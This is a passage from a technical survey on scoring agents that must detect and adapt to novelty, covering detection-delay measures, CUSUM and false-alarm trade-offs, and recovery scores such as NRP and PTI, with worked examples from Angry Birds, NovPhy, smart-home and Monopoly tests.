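| 1, instant detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, detection after 4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3, false alarm | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 4, missed | 0.33 | 0.50 | undefined | 0.00 | undefined |
| 5, detection after 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The false alarm in trial 3 gets a higher accuracy, recall and F1 than the correct detection in trial 2. It made the agent wrong on only three instances, and the agent was then right on all twenty altered instances without having noticed anything about them.

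These measures score each instance separately and ignore the order in which instances arrive. But an agent that sticks to its declaration makes only one decision in a trial, which is when to declare novelty. Compare trial 5 with a trial in which the agent declares novelty immediately, at instance 11, but withdraws the declaration from instance 21 on. Both have ten true positives and ten false negatives, so all five standard measures are identical, although the delay is 10 in trial 5 and 0 in the other trial. M1 is also identical, because it counts false negatives wherever they occur, but IDN differs. Order also matters in the neighbouring field of data streams, where an algorithm must identify new classes as data arrive. Gaudreault and Branco (2025), in *Prioritizing the Essential*, note that evaluating such algorithms requires specialised metrics that account for time, and that researchers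 still haven't agreed on how to evaluate them.

The mix of normal and altered instances also affects the standard measures, so two agents that detect nothing can get different scores. With 15 normal instances and 100 altered ones, an agent that declares novelty on the first instance of every trial has an accuracy of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.93, while an agent that never declares it has an accuracy of 0.13. Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix but gives both agents 0.5, and Pinto and colleagues argue that a good measure should give them 0.

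Standard measures also penalise a false alarm more heavily the earlier it comes. In a trial from the example, an agent that raises a lasting false alarm on instance 1 gets an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.97 if it does so on instance 10. Pinto and colleagues instead treat all false alarms as equally bad. They argue that the difference is a matter of luck, because the agent can't know how many normal instances are left.

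Precision is also undefined in a trial where the agent never declares novelty, so one such trial leaves the average over the whole set undefined. DARPA SAIL-ON sets precision to 0 in these cases, which makes an average possible but gives an agent that never declares novelty the same score as one whose declarations are all wrong.

The standard measures are still useful in image recognition, where a tester may want to know whether the agent can tell which individual pictures show a new class. The order of the pictures matters much less for that question. The programme's code calculates accuracy, precision, recall and F1 image by image for this purpose. These measures are unsuitable only for scoring when the agent noticed that the world had changed.

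### Two agents and eighteen novelties

Pinto and colleagues compared the two sets of measures on real agents in Angry Birds. Two agents, A and B, each played 50 trials with each of 18 novelties. Every trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 altered ones. They published detection scores for ten of the 36 combinations of agent and novelty, chosen to illustrate their argument. Six of the ten are enough to show that standard measures can mislead, but because the examples were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

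| Agent and novelty | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Correctly detected | False alarms | Mean delay (IDN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 1 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0% | 10% | none |
| B, novelty 8 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 54% | 0% | 52.89 |
| A, novelty 18 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 44% | 4% | 31.59 |
| B, novelty 7 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 74% | 2% | 39.19 |
| A, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 84% | 16% | 8.83 |
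| B, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 100% | 0% | 8.32 |

In the first two rows, agent A has higher accuracy and recall than agent B, even though it was worse at detecting novelty. A never detected novelty 1 correctly, while B detected novelty 8 in 54% of its trials and raised no false alarms. All of A's correct judgements about altered levels came from trials in which it had already raised a false alarm. Its recall of 0.10 is what it would get if it had raised false alarms in five of 50 trials and kept declaring novelty to the end of each.

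In the middle two rows, the standard measures are identical, but the share of correctly detected trials is 44% for A and 74% for B. With 50 trials each, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. If both agents had stuck to their declarations, their correct detections alone would have produced a recall of about 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B. B's actual recall was only 0.29, so it must have withdrawn many of its declarations, which is why the standard measures don't reflect its higher share of correct detections. Since the novelties were different, these rows are useful for comparing the measures but don't show which agent is better.

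The last two rows do compare the agents on the same novelty. Both have an accuracy of 0.93, but A raised a false alarm in 8 of its 50 trials and B in none. The false alarms barely lowered A's accuracy because normal levels made up so little of each trial. Balanced accuracy differs slightly, at 0.93 for A and 0.96 for B, but a reader couldn't work out from either measure how often A raised a false alarm.

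Agent B's result on novelty 8 also shows how much the choice between M1 and IDN can matter. On average, B first declared novelty with about 47 altered levels left, including the one it was on. If it had kept declaring novelty from then on, its recall would have been about 0.25. Its actual recall was 0.04, which means that it declared novelty on only about 7 levels in each trial where it detected the change. B must have withdrawn its declaration soon after making it, or kept changing its answer. Its IDN is 52.89, but its M1, which includes every false negative, would be about 93. The low accuracy that looks unfair to B therefore partly reflects real inconsistency, which neither IDN nor the share of correctly detected trials measures.

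Pinto and colleagues describe their measures as independent of trial length and of the number of instances before and after onset. Neither number appears in the formulas, but an agent's scores still depend on how long each phase lasts. The 2021 competition, for example, stopped after 40 altered levels. B's mean delay on novelty 8 was 52.89, so at least 7 of its 27 correct detections must have come after the 40th altered level. In trials of the competition's length, those would have been misses, and B's share of correctly detected trials would have been at most 40% instead of 54%.

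## Weighing detection delay against false alarms

An agent can nearly always detect novelty sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but it then raises more false alarms. A mean delay of five instances is impressive if the agent almost never raises a false alarm, but worth little if it raises one in every third trial. Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades as *quickest change detection*. Their results show roughly how low an agent's delay and false alarm rate can both be, and that some averages used in novelty evaluations are misleading.

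### Mean time to false alarm and worst-case delay

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th number. The rise is too small to see on a plot. A detector with its alarm threshold set at 2 detected it 60 numbers later. With the threshold at 1, the detector would have reacted much sooner, but it would already have raised a false alarm at the 112th number.

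The usual measure of false alarms in this field is the *mean time to false alarm*, also called the average run length. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines it as the expected number of observations before an alarm, assuming no change occurs. A higher value is better. If the mean time to false alarm is 100 games, the detector raises about one false alarm per 100 normal games, provided it restarts after each alarm.

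Delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change comes and on what the detector has observed by then. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the two standard definitions:

- Lorden (1971) takes the worst case twice. For each possible onset, he finds the earlier observations that leave the detector slowest to react and takes the mean delay after them. He then picks the onset with the longest mean delay.
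- Pollak (1985) takes the worst case only over onsets. For each onset, he averages the delay over all the histories in which the detector hasn't yet raised an alarm.

Lorden's measure of delay is never smaller than Pollak's. Lorden and Pollak both looked for the detector with the shortest delay among those whose mean time to false alarm meets a required minimum. Lorden's original definition counts the observation that triggers the alarm, as *NovPhy* does, but later surveys leave it out.

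Veeravalli and Banerjee describe Moustakides's interpretation of Lorden's and Pollak's measures of delay, in which an opponent chooses the onset to make the delay as long as possible. For Lorden's measure, the opponent sees the observations as they arrive, while for Pollak's the opponent knows only how well the detector performs. Novelty testers usually draw the onset at random beforehand instead. The mean delay in SAIL-ON's metrics is therefore an average over onsets, and an agent with a good average may still be slow to detect novelty that begins at the worst moment.

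### CUSUM worked by hand

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a detection procedure that Page published in 1954. Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games, and a novelty lowers its win rate to 40%. After each game, CUSUM adds to a running total the logarithm of the result's probability under the 40% win rate divided by its probability under the 80% win rate.

- A loss adds ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10
- A win adds ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69

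The sum never goes below zero, and the detector declares a change when the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a run of six games might go like this:

| Game | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 0 |
| 2 | Loss | 1.10 |
| 3 | Loss | 2.20 |
| 4 | Win | 1.50 |
| 5 | Loss | 2.60 |
| 6 | Loss | 3.70, alarm |

The floor at zero keeps past success from hiding a change. Without it, the sum would fall by an average of 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.33 per game in normal play. After 50 normal games it would be near −17, and it would take over 40 altered games to get back to zero.

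After the change, the sum rises by 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.38 per game on average. This number is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the results after and before the change, which measures how much evidence of the change one game provides. Veeravalli and Banerjee give two formulas for a threshold b:

- Mean delay ≈ b / 0.38
- Mean time to false alarm ≥ e^b

| Threshold | Approximate mean delay | Guaranteed mean time to false alarm |
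|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 games | 20 games |
| 4 | 10 games | 55 games |
| 5 | 13 games | 148 games |
| 6 | 16 games | 403 games |

The delay formula is an approximation that becomes more accurate as the threshold rises. The false-alarm formula gives a guaranteed minimum for the mean number of normal games before a false alarm, and the true mean is often higher. For a threshold of 3, working through the possible sequences of wins and losses gives a mean of about 100 games, five times the guaranteed minimum. The mean delay, starting from a sum of zero, is about 7 games, including the one that triggers the alarm.

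Raising the threshold by one point multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by 2.7 and adds fewer than three games of delay. When an agent has many false alarms and a short delay, an evaluator should therefore consider the effect of a slightly higher threshold, which would probably make the agent much more reliable with little added delay.

Better engineering can't remove the trade-off. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. These results assume that the observations are independent and that the detector is given both win rates. An agent can beat CUSUM run on wins and losses only by using richer information, such as where each bird landed.

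Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the novelty lowers the win rate only from 80% to 70%, one game provides 0.028 units of evidence instead of 0.38. Even a CUSUM detector designed for that drop would need about 106 games at a threshold of 3 and 177 at a threshold of 5. Most novelty trials have 40 or 100 altered games, so an agent may miss the drop because the trial is too short rather than because the agent is poor at detecting novelty.

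A novelty-aware agent also doesn't know in advance how far its win rate will fall. If it uses the steps of 1.10 and −0.69 and the win rate falls only to 70%, the sum still falls by an average of 0.16 per game, and the agent detects the change only through an unlucky run of losses. The same happens whenever the new win rate is above about 61%. A *generalised likelihood ratio* test avoids this problem by estimating the new win rate from the results so far. Lorden showed that, for a broad class of problems, as false alarms become rare, the test's delay approaches that of a detector given the new rate. However, the test has to keep the whole history in memory.

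The old win rate may be unknown too. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) therefore assume an initial period in which no change can happen, so the detector can learn what is normal. An agent has no such period in tests where novelty can begin as early as the second instance, unless it has learned the normal game beforehand.

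### Longer normal phases produce more false alarms

SAIL-ON's false-alarm measure is the share of trials with at least one false alarm, which depends on how many normal instances each trial has. If an agent has a chance q of raising its first false alarm on each normal instance, then after n normal instances

- share of false-alarm trials = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The CUSUM detector with a threshold of 3 has about a 1% chance of a false alarm on each normal instance. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after 15 normal instances and 33% after 40. The table applies this calculation to four published tests, assuming that every permitted length of the normal phase is equally likely.

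| Test | Normal instances | False-alarm trials at 1% per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 competition, Xue and colleagues | 0–10 | 5% |
| Angry Birds study, Pinto and colleagues | 10–20 | 14% |
| *NovPhy* | 1–40 | 18% |
| Smart home, Holder and colleagues | 29–49 | 32% |

The same tendency to raise false alarms looks six times worse in the smart home than in the competition. The share of trials with false alarms therefore can't be compared across tests, and neither can the share of correctly detected trials, because every false alarm also means one fewer correct detection.

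Pinto and colleagues count only whether a false alarm occurred, because the agent can't know how many normal instances are left. That is a good reason to treat early and late false alarms alike, but the share of trials with a false alarm still depends on trial length. The share works well for comparing agents on the same trials. For other comparisons, a tester can divide the number of first false alarms by the total number of normal instances played, counting each trial up to and including its first false alarm, or up to the onset of novelty if it had none.

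Suppose an agent plays 50 trials with 15 normal levels each and raises a false alarm in eight of them, on the eighth level on average. Counting each trial only up to and including its first false alarm, the agent has played 42 × 15 + 8 × 8 = 694 levels, so its rate is 8 / 694 = 1.2% per level, or one false alarm per 87 levels. This assumes the risk is about the same on every level. The risk may vary, for instance if the agent needs a few levels to learn what is normal, and a plot of first false alarms by level would show this.

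Another option is to measure false alarms within a window of fixed length. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes one such measure, the worst-case probability of a false alarm in the window. Tartakovsky argued that this measure suits many surveillance tasks better than the mean time to false alarm. A novelty tester could report the share of trials with a false alarm in the first ten normal instances, excluding trials with fewer than ten.

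Huang and Veeravalli point out that for any CUSUM detector with a fixed threshold, the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as the normal phase gets longer. They propose raising the threshold slowly over time. One choice of their settings keeps the total probability of a false alarm below 5% however long the run lasts, with a threshold of 8.1 at game 10 and 12.7 at game 100. For the agent whose win rate falls from 80% to 40%, detection then takes nearly 30 games if onset comes around game 10, compared with about 8 at a fixed threshold of 3.

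Short tests also can't show that false alarms are rare. An agent that raises none in 200 normal instances may still have a true rate of up to 1.5% per instance, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise at least one false alarm in 78% of runs with 100 normal instances.

### The fastest agent in NovPhy detected the least

In the theory of quickest change detection, the detector runs until it raises an alarm, so every change has a detection delay. But a novelty trial ends after a fixed number of instances, and if the agent hasn't declared novelty by then, the trial has no delay to average. The delay measures in SAIL-ON and *NovPhy* both exclude these trials. An agent that detects only the most obvious cases can therefore look faster than one that also detects the difficult ones.

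Of the four *NovPhy* agents with detection scores, Datalab and Eagle's Wing choose among several strategies, Pig Shooter aims only at pigs, and the fourth shoots at random. For each novelty, the table gives the share of correctly detected trials and the mean delay in those trials. Each delay includes the task in which the agent detected the novelty.

| Novelty | Datalab | Eagle's Wing | Pig Shooter | Random |
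|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 65%, 7.85 | 57%, 5.46 | 25%, 6.07 | 23%, 12.79 |
| Fan | 49%, 10.96 | 42%, 10.01 | 17%, 4.57 | 24%, 19.59 |
| Stronger updraught | 44%, 10.11 | 49%, 8.12 | 24%, 5.67 | 17%, 19.27 |
| Magnetic wood | 42%, 5.87 | 46%, 16.31 | 18%, 5.25 | 55%, 18.40 |
| Slingshot on the right | 27%, 3.47 | 28%, 7.49 | 8%, 3.86 | 1%, 4.00 |
| Inverted gravity | 44%, 4.75 | 35%, 5.50 | 1%, 2.50 | 40%, 14.64 |
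| Updraught turned downward | 43%, 11.62 | 55%, 12.28 | 19%, 5.73 | 39%, 15.06 |
| Storm | 46%, 7.36 | 46%, 11.00 | 7%, 4.80 | 26%, 18.14 |

Pig Shooter has the shortest average delay but by far the lowest share of correct detections. Under inverted gravity, it detected the change in 1% of its 200 trials, or about two, with a mean delay of 2.5 tasks. Datalab detected the change in 44% of its trials, with a mean delay of 4.75 tasks.

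Much of this happens because the agents rely on their own pass rates to detect novelty. Pig Shooter passes almost no tasks once the novelty has begun. The designers note that it generally gets the same result throughout a trial, so its pass rate rarely changes enough to trigger a detection. They attribute its quick detection in the few remaining trials to its deterministic choice of shots.

The same bias appears within the random agent's row. Its mean delay is between 12 and 20 tasks for seven of the novelties, but only 4 for the slingshot on the right, where it detected the novelty in just 1% of trials. That shorter delay doesn't mean the agent is better at detecting a moved slingshot.

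Its results for the other novelties also leave unclear how many correct detections come from luck. Suppose a detector ignores the game and has a 3% chance of declaring novelty on each task. With 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 altered ones, it would declare no novelty before onset and then declare it afterwards in about 40% of trials. Its mean delay in those trials would be about 16.5 tasks. The random agent's results under inverted gravity are close to this, with 40% correct detections and a mean delay of 14.64 tasks.

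Datalab's average share over the eight novelties is 45%, only slightly better than this detector's 40%, but its average delay is much shorter, at 7.75 tasks. Together, the two figures suggest that many of Datalab's detections were real responses to the change, though neither figure alone would be enough to establish this.

*NovPhy* also tried several window sizes and thresholds for each agent and kept the settings with the highest share of correctly detected trials. This somewhat inflates those shares, and it ignores delay. A different threshold might have detected slightly fewer changes much sooner.

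### Including the misses

For example, two agents might each play five trials with 20 altered instances and raise no false alarms. Agent P declares novelty after a delay of 1 in one trial and misses the other four. Agent Q has delays of 2, 3, 5 and 6 and misses one trial. The average delay over detected trials only is 1 for P and 4 for Q, so P looks better.

**Charging the full length.** The simplest correction gives each missed trial a delay equal to the whole post-novelty phase.

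- P: (1 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 5 = 16.2
- Q: (2 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 20) / 5 = 7.2

Q is now clearly ahead. Applying this to *NovPhy*'s inverted gravity, and counting 40 tasks for every trial without a correct detection, gives about 24 tasks for Datalab, 28 for Eagle's Wing, 30 for the random agent and 40 for Pig Shooter, which drops from first to last. These figures are rough because some of those trials were false alarms rather than misses, and the published results don't separate the two.

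Pinto and colleagues report false alarms and misses separately, which allows a cleaner calculation. Their agent A had a mean delay of 31.59 levels on novelty 18, and agent B had a mean delay of 39.19 levels on novelty 7. If false-alarm trials are left out and each miss is counted as 100 levels, the means become 69 for A and 54 for B, making B the faster agent.

The weakness of this correction is that the penalty for a missed change depends on how many altered instances the tester chose to run. Suppose one agent detects four of five changes instantly and misses the fifth, while another detects all five after a delay of 5 instances each. With 20 altered instances, the first agent's mean delay is 4, which beats the second agent's 5. With 100, the same behavior gives the first agent a mean of 20, and it loses.

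**Survival curves.** Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the event being studied. They plot the share of patients who haven't yet had the event at each point in time. For novelty detection, the curve shows the share of trials in which the agent hasn't yet declared novelty.

| Altered instances played | P, still undetected | Q, still undetected |
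|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% |

The curve doesn't require a made-up delay for misses, and it shows that P is ahead only at the very start. False-alarm trials should be left out of the curve and reported as a separate number beside it. Leaving them out matches Pollak's condition that the detector hasn't raised an alarm before onset.

A tester who wants a single number can read the median delay off the curve. It is 5 for Q and more than 20 for P, and a longer trial wouldn't change Q's. Huang and Veeravalli use a stricter number, *latency*, which is the delay that a detector exceeds with only a small chosen probability, whenever the novelty begins. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) fixes a window after onset and scores the probability of an alarm within it, given no earlier alarm. This suits tasks in which a late detection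 has no value. If the agent must react within four instances to prevent damage, Q scores 40% and P scores 20%.

**Delay against false-alarm rate.** A survival curve describes an agent at only one threshold. In 1999, Fawcett and Provost proposed the *activity monitoring operating characteristic*, which plots delay against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The table of CUSUM thresholds contains four points of such a curve, with time between false alarms in place of their rate. An agent whose curve lies below another's everywhere is the better detector, however many false alarms the user can accept. If the curves cross, the choice depends on that number.

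Pinto and colleagues rejected this curve because they were interested in whether a false alarm occurred, not in the rate. Plotting the share of trials with a false alarm on the horizontal axis meets that objection, as long as all the agents play the same trials. As before, the vertical axis should account for missed trials by showing either the median delay or the mean delay with a penalty for each miss.

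Their protocol already collects the data needed for the curve, since agents report a probability of novelty for every instance. A tester can apply different thresholds to the recorded probabilities without running the trials again. This works only if declaring novelty doesn't change what happens next. In the smart-home test, the agent gets correct labels after a declaration, and many agents start to play differently once they believe the world has changed. In both cases, each threshold needs its own set of trials.

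The choice between two agents depends on how much harm a false alarm does relative to delay. Suppose one agent has a mean delay of 8 games and false alarms in 14% of trials, and another has a mean delay of 13 games and false alarms in 2%. The second agent takes 5 more games to detect novelty but has false alarms in 12% fewer of all trials, so it is the better choice if a false alarm does more harm than 5 / 0.12 ≈ 42 games of undetected novelty. Pinto and colleagues recommend the simpler rule of preferring the agent that detects novelty in more trials, because its delay may improve later. That is sensible when picking a research direction, but for an agent that has to work now, a detection that comes too late may be useless.

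### Delay in reinforcement learning and language-model tests

Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, has its own version of these measures. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* tests agents that use a *world model*, a learned predictor of what they will observe next. Its main measure, the *average delay error*, is the mean detection delay over all episodes with the novelty, counted from the moment the novelty is first observable. The paper tests each detector on 300 such episodes per novelty.

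The paper compares a new detector, the KL bound, with an older one, RIQN. The KL bound declares novelty when an actual observation changes the world model's estimate of the situation more than it should, and it has no threshold to tune. RIQN measures how much observations differ from its predictions and feeds the errors into CUSUM, so users must set a threshold for each environment.

On a simulated cart that balances a pole, RIQN detected five of the six novelties faster. When the novelty was stronger damping, RIQN's average delay error was 1.66 steps, compared with 25.0 for the KL bound. But in the unchanged version of that environment, RIQN's false-positive rate was as high as 68%, while the KL bound's was at most 1% in every environment.

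The paper also reports the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen altered step gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For stronger damping, RIQN's AUC was 0.52 and the KL bound's was 0.77. RIQN's fast detections in this case were therefore probably false alarms that happened to come after the change, like those of *NovPhy*'s random agent. RIQN was also slow in the Atari game Boxing with one of the boxer's arms disabled, where its delay error was 347.5 steps, compared with 52.6 for the KL bound.

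Few tests of language-model agents measure both detection delay and false alarms. In the grid worlds of Warrier and colleagues, an agent must report when the world's behaviour changes, so a tester can separate reports that come too early from those that come too late. In *AdaExploreBench*, a hidden rule changes without warning, but a tester can't tell from the accuracy figures when a model noticed the change, or whether it noticed at all. A model could recover by slowly relearning which actions work, without ever concluding that the rule had changed.

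A tester could ask such a model after every case for the probability that the rule has changed. The answers would provide data for all the curves above, but asking reveals that a change is possible and may make the model look for one. Running some trials with the question and some without would show how much it affects accuracy. The question should also appear in runs where the rule never changes, because a model that has learned to expect a change may report one that didn't happen.

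## Scoring how far performance recovers

An agent can detect a novelty promptly and keep losing, so evaluators also measure how well it performs after the novelty appears. A raw result is hard to interpret. Winning 50% of the altered games is impressive if an agent that ignored the change would win 20%, but disappointing if that agent would win 70%. Most recovery scores therefore compare the agent's performance with a reference level that the evaluator must choose.

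### Two comparisons with the baseline agent

*Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) compares the agent's performance after novelty onset with the baseline agent's performance before it, to show whether the agent handles the changed world as well as a strong agent handles the familiar one. *Performance task improvement* (PTI) compares the two agents on the same post-novelty instances, to show how much better the agent does than one that does not adapt.

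If A is the mean performance of the novelty-aware agent and B that of the baseline agent, the definitions that Holder and colleagues use in the smart-home evaluation are:

- NRP = A_post / B_pre
- PTI = A_post / (A_post + B_post)

An NRP of 1 means the agent has matched the baseline's normal performance. A PTI of 0.5 means the two agents did equally well after onset. *Overall* PTI covers the whole post-novelty phase, *initial* PTI covers a short window right after onset, and *asymptotic* PTI covers the asymptotic window at the end. Holder and colleagues make each short window 10% of the trial, or 20 days.

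Pinto and colleagues add a *double-ended* measure, which needs no baseline because it compares the agent's late performance with its own early performance after onset:

- Double-ended score = A_late / (A_early + A_late)

Suppose the baseline agent wins 80% of its games before onset and 20% after. The novelty-aware agent wins 20% of its games just after onset, 50% of its last games, and 40% over the whole post-novelty phase.

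| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRP as a ratio, last games | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.625 |
| NRP as a share of the sum, last games | 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) | 0.385 |
| Initial PTI | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20) | 0.500 |
| Overall PTI | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) | 0.667 |
| Asymptotic PTI | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) | 0.714 |
| Double-ended score | 0.50 / (0.20 + 0.50) | 0.714 |

The last two scores are equal only because the agent started at the baseline's level. If it had won 40% of the first altered games, the double-ended score would be 0.556 and asymptotic PTI would still be 0.714.

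The novelty lowered the baseline's win rate by 60 percentage points, to 20%. The agent finished 30 points above that, so it recovered half of the loss. Its NRP of 0.625 is higher than the share it recovered because an agent that never adapted would still win 20% of its games, which gives an NRP of 0.25.

### One name for several formulas

The example gives NRP twice because published sources use the name for both a ratio and a share. A share of 0.385 and a ratio of 0.625 describe the same performance, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge the agent. The asymptotic scores have the same problem. The table applies each source's formula to the example.

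| Source | Name | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA SAIL-ON | NRP | A_late / B_pre | 0.625 |
| Holder and colleagues | Overall NRP | A_post / B_pre | 0.500 |
| Pinto and colleagues | NRP | A_post / (B_pre + A_post) | 0.333 |
| DARPA SAIL-ON | Asymptotic PTI | A_late / B_late | 2.500 |
| Holder and colleagues | Asymptotic PTI | A_late / (A_late + B_late) | 0.714 |
| Pinto and colleagues | Asymptotic NRP | A_late / (A_late + B_late) | 0.714 |

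The last row is the easiest to misread. Pinto and colleagues' asymptotic NRP switches to the baseline's post-novelty performance, so it is the same as asymptotic PTI, not their NRP restricted to the last instances. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, the team behind the fighter-jet scenario also planned to use asymptotic NRP.

The DARPA SAIL-ON client documentation defines overall PTI as a share but asymptotic PTI, on the same page, as a ratio. It describes the two in nearly the same words, so the ratio may be a mistake. Holder and colleagues confuse two scores when they cite an initial PTI above 1. A share can't exceed 1, and the score above 1 in their results is the initial NRP.

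*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* uses NRP in yet another way, for the size of the percentage change in win rate between the two phases. This compares the agent with its own earlier performance, not with a baseline agent. If a tester reports only the size of the change, a 20% rise and a 20% fall get the same score.

For a single trial, conversion is simple:

- share = ratio / (1 + ratio)
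- ratio = share / (1 − share)

Over many trials, dividing the agent's average score by the baseline's average only approximates the mean of the per-trial ratios. Suppose the agent wins five of the last ten games in each of two trials, while the baseline wins one in the first trial and three in the second. The ratios are 5 and 1.67, with a mean of 3.33, but dividing the agent's average by the baseline's gives 2.5.

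### Novelties that make the task easier or harder

Pinto and colleagues sort novelties by comparing the best performance an agent could achieve after onset with the baseline's normal performance. A *bonus* novelty allows better results than before, a *hazard* forces worse ones, and a *neutral* novelty leaves the best achievable result about the same.

NRP is misleading in the first two cases. In the fighter-jet scenario, a justified abort earns half as much as a win, so if a novelty puts the target out of reach, the best policy is to abort every time. If the baseline normally wins every mission, this policy gets an NRP of only 0.5 as a ratio, which wrongly suggests that the agent half failed. When a novelty makes the task easier, NRP is too high instead. If everyone's win rate rises from 80% to 95%, an agent that noticed nothing gets an NRP of 1.19. Its PTI is 0.5, which correctly indicates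 no advantage over the baseline.

The category depends on what an adapted agent could achieve, and an unadapted agent may perform differently. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes a novelty that gives Boardwalk, the most valuable property, its own colour, so its owner can build on it immediately. An agent that understands the change can benefit from it, but one that doesn't may lose to opponents who happen to use it.

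A tester can measure a novelty's effect on an unadapted agent in advance. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* reports the change in one Monopoly agent's win rate over 10,000 games for each novelty, and treats a difference of more than 9% as large. The best result any agent could achieve after the novelty is much harder to find, and neither NRP nor PTI includes it. In the worked example, the agent's 50% win rate is half a recovery if an ideal agent could return to 80%, but a nearly complete one if no agent could exceed 55%.

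Some benchmarks build the ceiling into the score. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether AI systems learn from a sequence of related tasks, scales each result between a baseline and a reference ceiling. Applied to the example, this gives

- ceiling of 0.80: (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50
- ceiling of 0.55: (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.55 − 0.20) = 0.86

The formula needs an upper limit on performance, which is difficult to find. Holder and colleagues ran what they called an ideal classifier, which had correct labels from the start and retrained after every day of the trial. Their novelty-aware agent outperformed it on one of the eight novelty types, so the classifier wasn't a true upper limit.

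*NovPhy* avoids the problem by generating only altered tasks that have a known solution, so the highest possible pass rate is 1. Its main recovery score is the pass rate over the last tasks of a trial, with no baseline. It also reports the area under the pass-rate curve, which reflects speed as well. As written, the formula for the first score sums over one more task than it divides by, so anyone implementing it should check the range.

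### Two agents in Angry Birds

Pinto and colleagues tested recovery with the same two agents, A and B, and the same trials with 100 altered levels that they used to test detection. They measured performance by game score. No single Angry Birds agent is clearly the best, so they used the mean score of three competition agents, Datalab, Naïve and Eagle's Wing, as the baseline. The early and late windows were ten levels each.

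The study reports eight combinations of agent and novelty, chosen as representative. All three scores are shares, so 0.5 means the two values being compared are equal. The last column, which is not from the study, shows roughly how well the baseline agents were doing at the end of the trial, as a percentage of their normal score. It is calculated by converting the first two scores to ratios and dividing one by the other.

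| Agent and novelty | Type | NRP | Asymptotic | Double-ended | Baseline's late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 113% |
| B, novelty 2 | Bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 113% |
| B, novelty 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 50% |
| A, novelty 4 | Bonus | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 96% |
| B, novelty 1 | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| B, novelty 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 52% |
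| A, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | unknown |
| B, novelty 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 5% |

The asymptotic scores show that neither agent A nor agent B had a real advantage over the baseline agents on novelty 2. Both have an NRP above 0.5 and seem to have done better than normal, but the baseline agents also scored about 13% more than usual without adapting.

The result for novelty 14 is more surprising. Although the novelty is a bonus, the baseline's score fell by about half, because only an agent that changed its play could benefit. Agent B nearly reached the baseline's normal level and finished with almost twice the baseline's late score (an asymptotic score of 0.65). A reader who saw only its NRP of 0.48 might have concluded that little had happened.

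The two scores differ most on novelty 15, a hazard, where B has an NRP of 0.12 and an asymptotic score of 0.74. Both are correct, because B kept about 14% of the baseline's normal score while the baseline kept about 5%. Pinto and colleagues conclude from the 0.74 that B adapted. B did do better than the baseline, but it was still failing at the task by any ordinary standard, and reporting only the asymptotic score would hide this.

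These conversions are rough because the published figures are averages over 50 trials. An average of 0.74 could mean that B scored nearly three times as much as the baseline in every trial. It could also mean that the baseline scored nothing in 74% of trials and B scored nothing in the rest, since B gets a share of 1 for scoring any points when the baseline scores none. Publishing the raw scores beside the shares would distinguish these cases.

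### The Monopoly agent's results

An outside evaluator tested the agent from *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) alongside agents from other SAIL-ON teams. The agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position from rents, prices and dice probabilities, which it updates when it sees they have changed. It played against three copies of a simple rule-based agent. The paper defines NRP as a ratio but reports the raw win rates of its agent and the best competitor.

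| Novelty | Agent's win rate | Best competitor | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 63.6% | 12.9 |
| Class, easy | 71.1% | 58.4% | 12.7 |
| Class, medium | 64.9% | 61.9% | 3.0 |
| Class, hard | 28.9% | 43.2% | −14.3 |
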